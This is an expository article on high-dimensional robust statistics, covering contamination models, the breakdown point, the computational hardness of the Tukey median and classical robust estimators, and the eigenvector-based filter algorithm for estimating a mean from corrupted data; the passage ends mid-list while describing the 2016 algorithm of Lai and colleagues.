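# Algorithmic robustness in high dimensions: the computational cost of learning from corrupted data

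## Corrupted data and what a robust estimator must do

Robust statistics is the study of methods that still give nearly correct answers when some of the data are wrong. The simplest case is estimating the centre of a list of numbers. Suppose five measurements of a length are 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 metres. The mean is 5.0, and so is the median, the middle value in order of size. If a clerk omits the decimal point and enters 4.80 as 480, the mean jumps to 100.04, while the median moves only to 5.1. A larger wrong entry would raise the mean further, without limit, but leave the median at 5.1.

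Robust estimation is easy when each measurement is a single number. But a modern data set may hold thousands of numbers about each person, cell or image, and for such data the estimators that best protect against false values take far too long to compute. In 2016, two groups of computer scientists published the first fast methods with strong guarantees, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) recount in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. The field that grew out of this work studies what a computer can learn from partly false data in a reasonable time.

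Statisticians call an estimator robust if its estimate stays close to the true value even when some of the data is corrupted. In machine learning, robustness often means instead that a trained model has similar loss on similar inputs, such as a photograph and a copy with faint noise added. Algorithmic stability is a separate property, which an algorithm has if its output or loss changes little when one training example changes.

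An estimator's accuracy guarantee can allow far more movement than altering the data actually causes. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, consider the median of n values from a normal distribution, one of which somebody alters. The usual accuracy guarantee limits the median's movement only to about 1/√n, but the median in fact moves by about 1/n. With 10,000 values, those figures are 0.01 and 0.0001. Accuracy and sensitivity to altered data are still related, and Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, traces the same algorithmic ideas through estimators for corrupted data, for data with many extreme values and for data that must stay private.

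### Tukey and Huber

The subject goes back to John Tukey's 1960 paper "A survey of sampling from contaminated distributions". Others had already noticed that real measurement errors do not quite follow the normal curve. According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Tukey's contribution was to see that standard procedures can fail badly under departures from that curve that nobody would notice in the data.

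Tukey's paper recalled an old dispute between Ronald Fisher and Arthur Eddington over how to measure spread, which Frank Hampel retells in the 1973 survey *Robust Estimation*. Fisher had stressed that on exactly normal data the mean absolute deviation is 88% as precise as the standard deviation, so it needs about 14% more data to match it. But the standard deviation loses this advantage once about two observations in a thousand come from a normal distribution three times as wide. When one value in ten comes from the wider distribution, Hampel puts the sample mean at about 70% of the best possible precision, while a trimmed mean, which drops a few extreme values at each end, keeps more than 95%.

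Peter Huber formulated the idea mathematically in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992). The paper studies contaminated normal distributions and finds estimators with the smallest worst-case variance, which are intermediate between the mean and the median. These estimators treat points near the centre as the mean does but limit the influence of points far away. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's paper the founding paper of the theory.

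### What the adversary may do

Researchers still use Huber's model of corrupted data, alongside two harsher ones. All three start from a clean distribution D, a sample size n and a dimension d, which is the number of coordinates in each data point. An imaginary adversary controls a fraction η of the data, called the corruption rate.

Under **Huber contamination**, the adversary picks an arbitrary distribution N in advance. Each data point comes from D with probability 1−η and from N with probability η, so the algorithm receives independent draws from the mixture (1−η)D + ηN. The adversary can insert false points but cannot choose which true points they replace.

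**Contamination in total variation distance** removes that restriction. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. The adversary may replace D with any distribution within distance η of it, which means moving up to η of D's probability elsewhere. For example, it can remove probability η from the upper tail and place it at any single point.

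Under **strong contamination** the adversary sees the whole clean sample before acting, and may replace any ηn of the points with arbitrary values. The points left alone are the inliers and the planted ones are the outliers. (When the data carry labels, this model goes by the name of nasty noise.)

A guarantee against the worst possible corruption also covers errors that no adversary caused, such as faulty sensors, copying mistakes and a slightly wrong model. Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Lecture 15*, notes from an MIT course, prove this for the slightly wrong model by pairing each draw from the true distribution with a draw from the nearest distribution in the model. The two draws differ with probability at most η, so the real data look like a corrupted sample from the model. They also point out that in security, strong contamination can describe a real attacker who plants false examples in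 a training set.

Each model gives the adversary more power than the one before. The mixture (1−η)D + ηN always lies within total variation distance η of D, so a total variation adversary can do everything Huber's adversary can. An adversary who sees the sample can imitate one who does not, apart from random fluctuation in the number of corrupted points. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also observes that when the adversary sees the data, replacing points is at least as powerful as only inserting or only deleting them. An impossibility proof against Huber's adversary therefore holds in all three models, and a guarantee against strong contamination does too, up to the fluctuation in the number of corrupted points.

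An adversary gains little by seeing the sample if data are plentiful. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, take any algorithm that withstands total variation contamination, collect a polynomially larger sample, and run the algorithm on a random subset. The adversary has to choose its corruptions before it knows which points will be in the subset, so it can't tailor them to the points the algorithm will use. The result is nearly the same as if the adversary had never seen the data, and the new procedure is still fast if the original algorithm was.

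An adversary that sees the sample can sometimes force an algorithm to use much more data. Blanc and Valiant consider estimating the size of an unknown subset of m possible values from uniform draws, when the adversary can only delete data. About √m samples suffice if the adversary acts blindly, but every algorithm needs about m, up to logarithmic factors, if the adversary sees the sample. A natural method is to count repeated values, and an adversary that sees the repeats can delete them. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) goes further for insertions, showing that some classes of distributions are learnable against a blind adversary but not against one that sees the sample.

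### Breakdown point and the size of the error

The classical measure of protection is the breakdown point, the largest fraction of the data that an adversary can change while the estimate stays within some finite distance of its original value. For the mean it is 0. For the median of n values it is ⌊(n−1)/2⌋/n, which is two fifths for the five lengths above and approaches one half as n grows. The breakdown point cannot exceed one half, because an adversary who controls half of the data can present an equal mixture of two distributions, and no algorithm can then tell which half was genuine.

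An estimator's error can be finite but still large. In *Short course on robust statistics*, Loh (2025) calculates the error of the median under Huber contamination when the clean data follow a standard normal distribution. The adversary does the most damage by placing every false point on the same side. The median then settles at the value b where (1−η)Φ(b) = 1/2, so b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−η))), where η is the fraction of false data and Φ(b) is the probability that a clean value falls below b. In units of the standard deviation, the error is 0.013 when 1% of the data are false, 0.14 at 10%, 0.43 at 25% and 2.06 at 49%. The median's error is therefore still finite at 49% corruption, but the estimate is of little use. Huber thought it just as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to accept one below 5%.

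Seeing the sample does not help the adversary much against the median. Changing ηn values shifts the rank of any other value by at most ηn, so the corrupted median stays between the values ranked ηn places below and above the middle of the clean sample. For normal data, both values lie within a distance of order η of the true mean, plus a sampling error of order 1/√n.

### Why more data cannot remove the error

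As the sample grows, the error shrinks towards zero if the data is clean, but corruption leaves some error that no algorithm can remove.

Two normal distributions with variance 1, A with mean −b and B with mean +b, overlap almost entirely when b is small. The curve that follows the higher of their two densities at each point has area 1+δ under it, where δ is the total variation distance between A and B. Dividing the curve by 1+δ gives a probability distribution Z. Z is a mixture of A and a bump on the right, where B's density is higher, and the bump has weight δ/(1+δ). Z is also a mixture of B and a bump of the same weight on the left. If δ/(1+δ) equals η, Huber's adversary can therefore turn clean data from either A or B into data from Z. An algorithm that receives draws from Z, even infinitely many, cannot tell whether the clean data came from A or B, so its estimate of the mean is wrong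 by at least b in one of the two cases.

For small η this b is about 1.25η, and at η = 1% it is 0.013. Solving for b exactly gives Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−η))), which is also the worst error of the median. So in one dimension, when the sample is large, no estimator has a smaller worst-case error than the median against Huber's adversary.

*Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook, gives the argument for any pair of distributions. Total variation contamination makes the problem slightly harder, because the average of A and B lies within η of both whenever A and B are within 2η of each other.

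The argument carries over to any number of dimensions d, where error is usually measured as the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true means. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the coordinates, so small errors add up. For example, an error of 0.01 in each of 10,000 coordinates gives a Euclidean error of 1. Two Gaussians with identity covariance (variance 1 in every direction and no correlations) differ only along the line that joins their means, so the adversary can repeat the construction along that line. Euclidean error of order η is therefore unavoidable whatever the dimension, but this lower bound does not grow with d.

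The lowest achievable error depends on how freely the adversary may act. In linear regression, if a weaker adversary chooses the corruptions without looking at the data, the error can vanish even when most observations are outliers, according to *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025).

### How the limit depends on the clean data

That argument relied heavily on the Gaussian assumption. If the clean data could follow any distribution, a cluster holding 1% of the points a million units away could be either false or genuine, and the mean would differ by 10,000 units between the two cases. Some assumption about the inliers is therefore necessary, and the weaker it is, the more damage the adversary can do.

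A common weak assumption is bounded covariance, meaning that the variance is at most 1 in every direction. Bahng and Zhang compare a distribution that always gives 0 with one that gives 0 with probability 1−η and 1/√η with probability η. The second has mean √η and variance 1−η, which the assumption permits. When η = 1%, it gives 10 one time in a hundred and has mean 0.1. No estimator can tell whether the tens are genuine or corrupted, so none can avoid an error of order √η.

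Sub-Gaussian data, whose tails thin out at least as fast as those of a Gaussian, fall in between. Reflecting the lowest 1% of a standard normal distribution to the high side raises the mean by 0.053. The upper tail doubles but stays thin, and the variance hardly changes. In general, the lowest fraction η of a normal distribution lies about √(2 log(1/η)) from the centre, so reflecting it shifts the mean by order η√log(1/η). An algorithm can recognise the lopsided tails as corruption if it may assume the data are exactly Gaussian, but not if it may assume only that the tails are thin.

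| Assumption on the clean data | Order of the unavoidable error | Error forced at η = 1% | Error forced at η = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, identity covariance | η | 0.013 | 0.00013 |
| Sub-Gaussian, identity covariance | η√log(1/η) | 0.027 | 0.0004 |
| Covariance at most 1 in every direction | √η | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Each figure is half the distance between the two means in that example. At 1% corruption, the figure under the weakest assumption is four times the figure under the strongest, and at 0.01% it is forty times.

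These orders are also attainable. In one dimension, the median reaches the Gaussian limit, and a trimmed mean reaches the other two. The trimmed mean drops slightly more than ηn values at each end, so any remaining outliers lie within the range of the inliers and can have little effect on the estimate.

### Error, samples and running time

A robust algorithm is judged by its error, the number of samples it needs and its running time. Sample complexity is the number of data points an algorithm needs to reach a given error with a given probability. For a Gaussian in d dimensions with a fraction η of the data corrupted, Iverson and colleagues show that the best possible error is η + √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the ordinary sampling error, which falls to η when n is about d/η². With 100 dimensions and 1% corruption, that is a million points, ignoring constants, and more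 data would reduce the error very little.

Running time is polynomial if some fixed power of d and n bounds it. An algorithm that takes d³ steps needs a million of them at d = 100, while one that takes 2^d steps needs about 10³⁰. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient when it runs in polynomial time. (In the older statistical literature the same word refers to low variance.)

A robust estimator can achieve low error with a modest number of samples. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an algorithm that, under strong contamination, estimates the mean of a Gaussian with identity covariance to within order η from about d/η² points. With enough samples, its error depends on η but not on the dimension d. However, its running time grows exponentially with d. Before 2016, every known polynomial-time estimator could tolerate only a negligible fraction of outliers in high dimensions, even for this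 simple task.

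## Why the median becomes expensive in many dimensions

The median of a list of numbers is robust to false values, so statisticians have proposed several versions of it for points in d dimensions. Some can be computed quickly, but their error grows with d. The Tukey median avoids this growth, but every known exact method for finding it takes time exponential in d.

Suppose the clean data follow a Gaussian distribution in d = 10,000 dimensions, with mean 0 and identity covariance, and the sample is so large that sampling error is negligible. Huber's adversary controls a fraction η = 0.1 of the data and puts all of those points at (1, 1, …, 1). These outliers lie at distance √10,000 = 100 from the true mean. Typical inliers are about as far away, because an inlier's squared distance is the sum of 10,000 squared standard normal values that average 1 each. About 95% of inliers lie between 98.6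 and 101.4 from the mean.

### Three cheap estimates

The sample mean is (0.1, …, 0.1), because each coordinate averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. This is 0.1 × 100 = 10 away from the true mean. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* that fitting the Gaussian by maximum likelihood gives the same answer.

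**The coordinate-wise median** takes the median of each coordinate separately. In every coordinate, 90% of the values follow a standard normal distribution and 10% equal 1, so the median is 0.14, its one-dimensional error at 10% corruption. Across all coordinates, the error is 0.14 × √10,000 = 14. This is worse than the mean's error, though moving the outliers further away would increase only the mean's error.

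**The geometric median** is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. By symmetry it lies on the line from the true mean to the outliers, at some distance t from the true mean. A typical inlier lies almost at right angles to this line, so its distance from the estimate is close to √(t² + d). A small step towards the outliers shortens the distance to each outlier by the whole step, but lengthens the average distance to the inliers by only t/√(t² + d) of it. At the minimum the two effects balance:

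0.9 × t/√(t² + 10,000) = 0.1

The solution is t = 100/√80, or about 11.2. The estimate can move this far because the move increases its distance to a typical inlier only slightly, from 100 to 100.6.

The same calculations work for any η below one half and any d. The outliers at (1, …, 1) shift the mean by η√d. When η is small, the coordinate-wise median has an error of about 1.25η in each coordinate, or about 1.25η√d overall. For the geometric median, the balance gives an error of t = η√d/√(1−2η). In *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) use this balance to prove that the geometric median's error can be of order η√d, and also show that the coordinate-wise median's error is never of a larger order. In 10,000 dimensions, η would have to stay below about 0.8% to keep the coordinate-wise median within distance 1 of the truth.

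### Hiding the outliers

Discarding distant points does not help. A cut-off distance below 100 removes more than half of the inliers, and one above 100 keeps every outlier. The University of Washington lecture notes *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025) explain that, for any d, the cut-off must be at least of order √d, and outliers just inside it can move the mean by order η√d.

An algorithm does not know the true mean, so it must measure distances from an estimate, which can make matters worse. The inliers are about 101 from the coordinate-wise median and the outliers only 86, so dropping the farthest points would remove only inliers. A rule that also dropped unusually near points would catch these outliers, but the adversary could then move them to (1.15, …, 1.15), which is 101 from the coordinate-wise median.

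The adversary can scatter the outliers to avoid the suspicious sight of a tenth of the data at one point. Adding independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every coordinate puts the outliers about 14 apart and 100.5 from the true mean, and they still move the sample mean by 10. They remain closer together than inliers, which are typically 141.4 apart. To hide that too, the adversary can draw each coordinate of each outlier from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and variance 0.99. Two such outliers are typically 140.7 apart, and these distances vary by about 1 from pair to pair, so the distance between a single pair isn't enough to identify them as outliers. The sample mean then moves by 1, which is still seven times the 0.14 error that no estimator can avoid at η = 0.1.

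If the adversary scattered the outliers in random directions, nobody could tell them from inliers, but they would do little harm because their effects on the mean would largely cancel, as Diakonikolas and Kane explain. Outliers at ordinary distances from the mean do serious damage only when many of them lie in roughly the same direction from it.

### Tukey's median

An error of 14 goes unnoticed when the 10,000 coordinates are examined separately, because it is only 0.14 in each. The outliers are easy to see along the diagonal, the direction of (1, …, 1), where the projected inliers follow a standard normal distribution and the outliers sit at 100. The median of the projected data is 0.14, so a one-dimensional median reduces the error in this direction from 14 to 0.14.

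The Tukey median takes every direction into account. It rests on Tukey depth, also called halfspace depth. Draw a flat boundary through a point y and count the fraction of the data on one side, including the boundary itself. The depth of y is the smallest fraction that any such boundary can give:

depth(y) = minimum over unit vectors v of the fraction of data points x with v·(x − y) ≥ 0

A Tukey median is a point of greatest depth. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. Among the lengths 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, the median 5.0 has the greatest depth, 3/5, while 4.8 has depth 1/5.

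In the 10,000-dimensional example, the true mean has depth 0.45, because a boundary through it can have half of the inliers and none of the outliers on one side. The coordinate-wise median has depth 0.1, because almost nothing except the outliers lies beyond it along the diagonal. A point at distance r from the true mean has depth at most 0.9Φ(−r) + 0.1, which is below 0.45 once r exceeds 0.28. The true mean has depth at least 0.45 wherever the adversary puts the outliers, so the Tukey median is always within 0.28 of it.

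This bound does not depend on the dimension. The University of Washington notes prove a similar bound under strong contamination, for η below one sixth. With plenty of data, the error is at most Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 3η), which is of order η for small η and equals 0.84 at η = 0.1.

| Estimator | Error in the example | Growth with η and d | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, distant points removed | 10 | η√d | low |
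| Coordinate-wise median | 14 | η√d | low |
| Geometric median | 11.2 | η√d | low |
| Tukey median | at most 0.28 | η | exponential in d |

### Searching the directions

A finite set of directions is enough to estimate the mean with an error of order η. The algorithm uses a set of unit vectors such that every possible direction lies within 60° of at least one of them. It projects the data onto each vector and takes the median, which is within some b of the projected true mean, where b is of order η. It then uses linear programming to find a point y whose projection onto each vector lies within b of that vector's median. Such a point exists because the true mean meets all these conditions.

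The projections of y and the true mean now differ by at most 2b along each chosen vector. One of those vectors lies within 60° of the line from the true mean to y, so projecting onto it preserves at least half the line's length. So y is at most 4b from the true mean, or 0.56 in the example. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an exponential-time algorithm with this structure.

The computation is slow because it uses so many vectors. The set must contain a vector within 60° of every direction. In 10,000 dimensions, the directions within 60° of a given vector make up less than one part in 10⁶²⁴ of all directions, so the set needs more than 10⁶²⁴ vectors. In d dimensions the number is 2^O(d), so it grows exponentially with d.

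A common shortcut is to compute depth from a limited number of random directions. *On the quality of randomized approximations of Tukey's depth* (Briend, Lugosi and Oliveira, 2023) analyses this shortcut for uncorrupted data from log-concave distributions, a class that includes the Gaussians. If the distribution is also symmetric, about d log d random directions are enough to locate the Tukey median to within a constant distance, given many more than d² data points. But estimating the depth of a point that is neither very deep nor very shallow takes exponentially many directions.

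The shortcut fails on corrupted data, even for locating the median. With d log d random directions, about 92,000 in the example, a point 5 units from the true mean towards the outliers will almost certainly look at least as deep as the true mean, because none of the directions is close enough to the diagonal to show that the point is shallower.

### Estimators that are NP-hard to compute

A better exact algorithm is unlikely to avoid exponential running time on every data set. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling and routing problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

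This expectation rests on a 1978 result from Johnson and Preparata's *The Densest Hemisphere Problem*. The problem is to find the hemisphere that contains the most of n given points on a sphere. It came from political science, where each point represents a voter's views on d issues and the centre of the best hemisphere is a platform that a majority is likely to support. Johnson and Preparata proved the problem NP-hard when n and d can both grow, by translating logical puzzles into specially built sets of points. For fixed d, they gave an algorithm that takes about n^(d−1) log n steps. With 1,000 points, that is roughly 10⁷ steps in three dimensions and 10²⁸ in ten.

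*Exact computation of the halfspace depth* (2014) describes finding a point's depth as essentially the same problem as finding the hemisphere with the most data. With the point as the origin, the halfspace with the least data lies opposite that hemisphere. Briend and colleagues state that even approximating the depth is NP-hard.

Other classical estimators have the same difficulty. Bernholt (2006), in *Robust Estimators are Hard to Compute*, proved nine of them hard, including these three:

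- The minimum volume ellipsoid estimator looks for the smallest ellipsoid that contains a set share of the points, such as half.
- The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator looks for the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant.
- Least median of squares looks for the regression plane with the smallest median squared error.

Bernholt gives the shared proof in a German doctoral thesis, *Effiziente Algorithmen und Komplexität in der robusten Statistik* (2006). It asks whether a given share of the points, at least half, lies exactly on one hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension d−1. If so, the best ellipsoid's volume, the best determinant and the best regression error are all zero, so computing any of these estimators exactly would answer the question. Bernholt shows that the question is NP-hard by encoding a known hard problem about networks in the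 coordinates of the points.

As with depth, the difficulty depends on the dimension. *The complexity of computing the MCD estimator* (2004) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for fixed dimension d and proves that the problem is NP-hard when d varies. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) still lists computing the exact minimum volume ellipsoid as NP-hard.

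Citations for the hardness of computing the Tukey median itself are less careful. The University of Washington notes credit Bernholt with proving it NP-hard, but the Tukey median is not among Bernholt's nine estimators. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite Johnson and Preparata, whose theorem corresponds to measuring the depth of a given point, but a method might conceivably find the deepest point without measuring depths. Bernholt attributes the hardness result for halfspace depth to a 2000 paper by Amenta, Bern, Eppstein and Teng.

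### Why this does not make robust estimation hard

It is tempting to conclude that robust estimation in many dimensions is itself intractable. The proofs do not show this, for two reasons.

NP-hardness concerns the worst possible input. Johnson and Preparata's proof uses points whose coordinates, chosen from −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 4, encode a logical puzzle, and Bernholt's uses points deliberately placed on common hyperplanes. In robust estimation, however, at least half of the data, and 90% in the example, are random draws from a well-behaved distribution. Bernholt acknowledges that statisticians usually assume points lie in general position, which rules out such exact coincidences, and that this assumption seems incompatible with the proof.

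This reason alone is not decisive, because the adversary still chooses some of the points and could perhaps choose them to make an estimator hard to compute on otherwise random data. Practical methods can fail on random data. Bernholt tested Fast-LTS, a popular search method for robust regression, on 1,000 random points, 550 near one plane and 450 near another. The method always found the majority's plane in five dimensions, but in 18 dimensions it did so in only 0.006% of runs. That result covers only one search method, though, and is little evidence of what others could do.

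The second, stronger reason is that a hardness proof for the Tukey median applies only to that estimator, while the task is to find any point close to the true mean. This can be much easier than computing the median. On clean Gaussian data, for example, the sample mean is as accurate as any estimator, up to constants, and takes a single pass through the data, so nobody needs to find the deepest point. With corrupted data the sample mean no longer works, but another estimator that is fast to compute might.

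A proof that the task is hard would have to rule out every fast algorithm on mostly random data, and such evidence exists only for some other robust problems. For the mean of a Gaussian with identity covariance, the 2016 algorithms avoid the Tukey median by looking for the extra variance that harmful outliers create.

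## Detecting harmful outliers by their variance: the filter algorithm

Outliers that together shift the sample mean in one direction also raise the variance of the data in that direction. A computer can quickly find the direction of largest variance, even in thousands of dimensions.

If a fraction η of the data are outliers and they move the mean by δ in some direction, they must lie an average of δ/η from the true mean in that direction. Their average squared distance is at least the square of their average distance, so they add at least η × (δ/η)² = δ²/η to the average squared distance of the data from the true mean. In the 10,000-dimensional example, where a tenth of the data sit at (1, …, 1) and move the mean by 10, this is 1,000. Variance measures spread around the sample mean instead, which lowers the figure by 10² = 100, to 900.

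The covariance matrix of a data set gives the variance in every direction. Its top eigenvector is the direction of largest variance, and its largest eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. Standard methods find both in polynomial time, without the exponential search that the Tukey median seems to require. In the example, the top eigenvector points along the diagonal, and the largest eigenvalue is 900.9 instead of 1.

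The outliers that the adversary scattered to look like inliers can also be detected. They move the mean by only 1, but the largest eigenvalue is still 10. Along the diagonal, the inliers cluster around 0 and the outliers around 10.

### Stable sets

A small top eigenvalue rules out harmful outliers only if the inliers satisfy a further condition. Under strong contamination, the adversary can also delete clean points. If this could greatly reduce the variance of the remaining clean points, outliers could add that variance back without raising the total above its original level. The guarantees therefore require the clean sample to be a stable set, meaning that its mean and variance barely change when any η fraction of its points is removed.

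Diakonikolas and Kane give the exact definition for clean data with mean μ and identity covariance. A finite set S is (η, δ)-stable, where δ ≥ η, if the following hold for every unit vector v and every subset S′ that contains at least a fraction 1−η of S:

1. The average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is within δ of 0.
2. The average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ is within δ²/η of 1.

The tolerance δ²/η is the amount that outliers would add if they moved the mean by δ.

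For example, in an unlimited sample from a Gaussian with η = 0.1, deleting the lowest tenth of the values in some direction moves the mean by 0.195. Deleting the tenth farthest from the centre reduces the variance from 1 to 0.62. Both conditions therefore hold with δ = 0.195, which allows the variance to change by 0.38.

For sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, δ is of order η√log(1/η), and a random sample of order d/η² points is stable with high probability. If the data is only known to have variance at most 1 in every direction, δ rises to order √η, but about d/η points are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm cannot check whether the clean sample is stable, because it has access only to the corrupted data.

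### The variance certificate

Suppose an adversary replaces a fraction η of an (η, δ)-stable set, producing the data T. If the largest eigenvalue of T's covariance matrix is at most 1+λ, then the sample mean of T is within O(δ + √(ηλ)) of the true mean μ.

To prove this, let a be the mean of the remaining inliers, b the mean of the outliers, and D the distance between them. Along the line through a and b, the variance of T is

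(1−η)V + ηW + η(1−η)D²

where V and W are the variances of the inliers and the outliers along that line. The proof bounds D and then the error:

- The whole expression is at most 1+λ, and W is at least 0.
- V is at least 1 − δ²/η − δ². The second stability condition keeps the inliers' average squared distance from μ above 1 − δ²/η, and measuring from a instead of μ lowers it by at most δ².
- Rearranging gives η(1−η)D² ≤ λ + η + δ²/η + δ². Since δ ≥ η, the right-hand side is at most λ + 3δ²/η.
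- Since η is below one half, D is at most √(2λ/η) + √6·δ/η.
- The sample mean of T lies on the line from a to b, at distance ηD from a, and a is within δ of μ. The error is therefore at most δ + ηD, which is less than 3.5δ + 1.5√(ηλ).

The constants in the bound are loose. Suppose η = 0.1, the clean data are Gaussian and the largest eigenvalue is 1.23, which is 1 + η log(1/η). The bound then allows an error of about 0.9, but under Huber contamination with unlimited data, outliers that moved the mean by more than 0.19 would push the eigenvalue above 1.23. When the eigenvalue is small, many outliers may remain in the data, but they can do little harm.

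### The filter

If the largest eigenvalue is too big, the eigenvector shows where to look for outliers. The filter repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the mean m and the covariance matrix of the current data.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector v.
3. If the eigenvalue is at most 1+λ, return m and stop.
4. Otherwise, give each point x the score (v·(x − m))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
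5. Remove points with extreme scores, or reduce their weight, and go back to step 1.

The threshold λ is a constant multiple of δ²/η, so √(ηλ) is of order δ and the final error is too.

In the example, one round is enough. Along the diagonal, the sample mean is at 10, the inliers cluster around 0 and the outliers are at 100. Removing every point more than, for example, 50 from the sample mean removes all the outliers and no inliers. The largest eigenvalue of the remaining data's covariance matrix is 1, so the filter stops. The error, which was 10, is now only sampling error.

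The filter also removes almost all of the disguised outliers. Along the diagonal, the sample mean is now at 1, and removing every point more than 5 from it misses about 3 in 100,000 outliers and discards about 3 in 100,000 inliers.

The top eigenvector does not always point towards the error in the mean. Lai and colleagues note that an adversary can use a few outliers as decoys. Suppose the adversary puts 1% of the data at ±100 on the first coordinate axis, half on each side, and 9% at 30 on the second axis. The decoys cancel out, so the mean is wrong only along the second axis, by 2.7. But the largest eigenvalue is 100.9, along the first axis. The filter removes the decoys in the first round. The largest eigenvalue is then 75.3, along the second axis, and the second round removes the other outliers.

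### Why the filter removes more outliers than inliers

In these examples, a wide gap separates the outliers from the inliers. In general the two groups overlap, so the filter has to remove some inliers too. Diakonikolas and Kane trace the idea of removing outliers along the top eigenvector to earlier work on learning linear separators from corrupted examples. The algorithm in that work removed only points that had to be outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

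The filter can avoid this growth by removing at least as many outliers as inliers on average. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that it can always do so when the clean sample is stable. Their version keeps the scores of the ηn highest-scoring points and sets all other scores to zero. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1+λ, with λ above 8δ²/η and η small:

- The original scores of all n points add up to n(1+λ). Stability limits the inliers' share to little more than n, so the outliers hold at least two thirds of the excess nλ.
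- There are at most ηn outliers, so the ηn highest-scoring points together hold at least as much as the outliers do, which is more than 5nδ²/η.
- The inliers among those points can hold only a little over 2nδ²/η. If they held more, deleting them from the clean sample would change its variance by more than stability allows.

The outliers therefore account for at least half of the remaining score. The filter removes each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, so on average it removes at least as many outliers as inliers. Each round always removes the highest-scoring point, so the process ends after at most n rounds.

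An unlucky run could still remove too many inliers. The proof bounds this risk using the total number of missing inliers and surviving outliers. This total starts at 2ηn and never rises on average, so with probability at least 2/3 it stays below 6ηn throughout the run. The clean sample must therefore remain stable when a fraction 6η of it is missing, and this requirement changes the error only by a constant factor.

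Reducing each point's weight in proportion to its score, instead of deleting points at random, makes the filter deterministic. But it can be slower, because a round may reduce only one point's weight to zero.

The original filter for Gaussian data uses a fixed cut-off. It finds a distance from the mean along v beyond which the data contain several times as many points as a Gaussian would, and deletes everything farther out, so fewer than a third of the deleted points are inliers. Such a distance must exist when the eigenvalue is too large, because otherwise nearly all the outliers would lie within about √log(1/η) of the mean along v and could add only about η log(1/η) to the variance.

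Data with only bounded covariance have no such known tail. For these data, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) sets the cut-off at a random fraction of the largest deviation, with larger fractions more likely.

### Choosing weights by convex programming

Diakonikolas and colleagues also introduced a method that weights points instead of deleting them. The weights sum to 1 and none exceeds 1/((1−η)n), so no small group of points can dominate. The algorithm searches for weights that make the variance small in every direction. Such weights exist, because equal weights on the inliers meet these conditions. The certificate also holds for weighted data, so any weights that meet the conditions give an accurate mean.

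If the true mean were known, this would be a convex problem, a kind that general-purpose algorithms solve in polynomial time. The average squared distance from a fixed point depends linearly on the weights, so any blend of two acceptable sets of weights is also acceptable. Measuring from the weighted mean instead makes the problem non-convex, because that mean changes with the weights.

The solution is a procedure called a separation oracle. Given unacceptable weights, it produces a linear inequality that they violate and that equal weights on the inliers satisfy. It does so in three steps:

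1. Compute the weighted mean m and the top eigenvector v of the weighted covariance matrix. Treat m as fixed from here on.
2. Under the current weights, the average of (v·(x − m))² is 1+λ.
3. Under equal weights on the inliers, the average is only 1 + O(δ²/η + ηλ), which is smaller when η is small and λ is a large multiple of δ²/η. A limit between the two averages gives the inequality.

The ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for convex problems, uses a sequence of such inequalities to shrink the region it searches. It runs in polynomial time but is too slow for practical use. At first, it was proven to need only about d/η² points, while the known bound for the filter was much higher. The 2018 paper lowered the filter's bound to d/η², up to logarithmic factors.

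Later work showed that simpler methods can handle the non-convex problem. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) analyses four methods that adjust the weights step by step. Like the filter, they compute one top eigenvector per step, and they reach the best possible error when the covariance is known.

### Error rates and the two papers of 2016

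The error and the sample size depend on how stable the clean data are. Diakonikolas and Kane list these rates. The last two columns show their values for d = 10,000 and η = 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the sample size.

| Clean data | Order of the error | Order of the sample size | Error | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, identity covariance | η√log(1/η) | d/η² | 0.02 | 100 million |
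| Bounded fourth moments, identity covariance | η^(3/4) | d/η^(3/2) | 0.03 | 10 million |
| Covariance at most 1 in every direction | √η | d/η | 0.1 | 1 million |

No algorithm can achieve a smaller order of error for any of these classes. If the data are exactly Gaussian, the limit is η, so the filter's error is larger by a factor of √log(1/η), or 2.1 at 1% corruption. (Whether a fast algorithm can remove this factor is a question for the hardness results.)

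The filter and the convex program come from one of the two founding papers of 2016. Lai and colleagues, who wrote the other, deal with decoys differently. Their algorithm for Gaussian data works as follows:

1. Discard or down-weight points much farther than √d from the coordinate-wise median. The remaining outliers can then add only about ηd to the variance, summed over d perpendicular directions.
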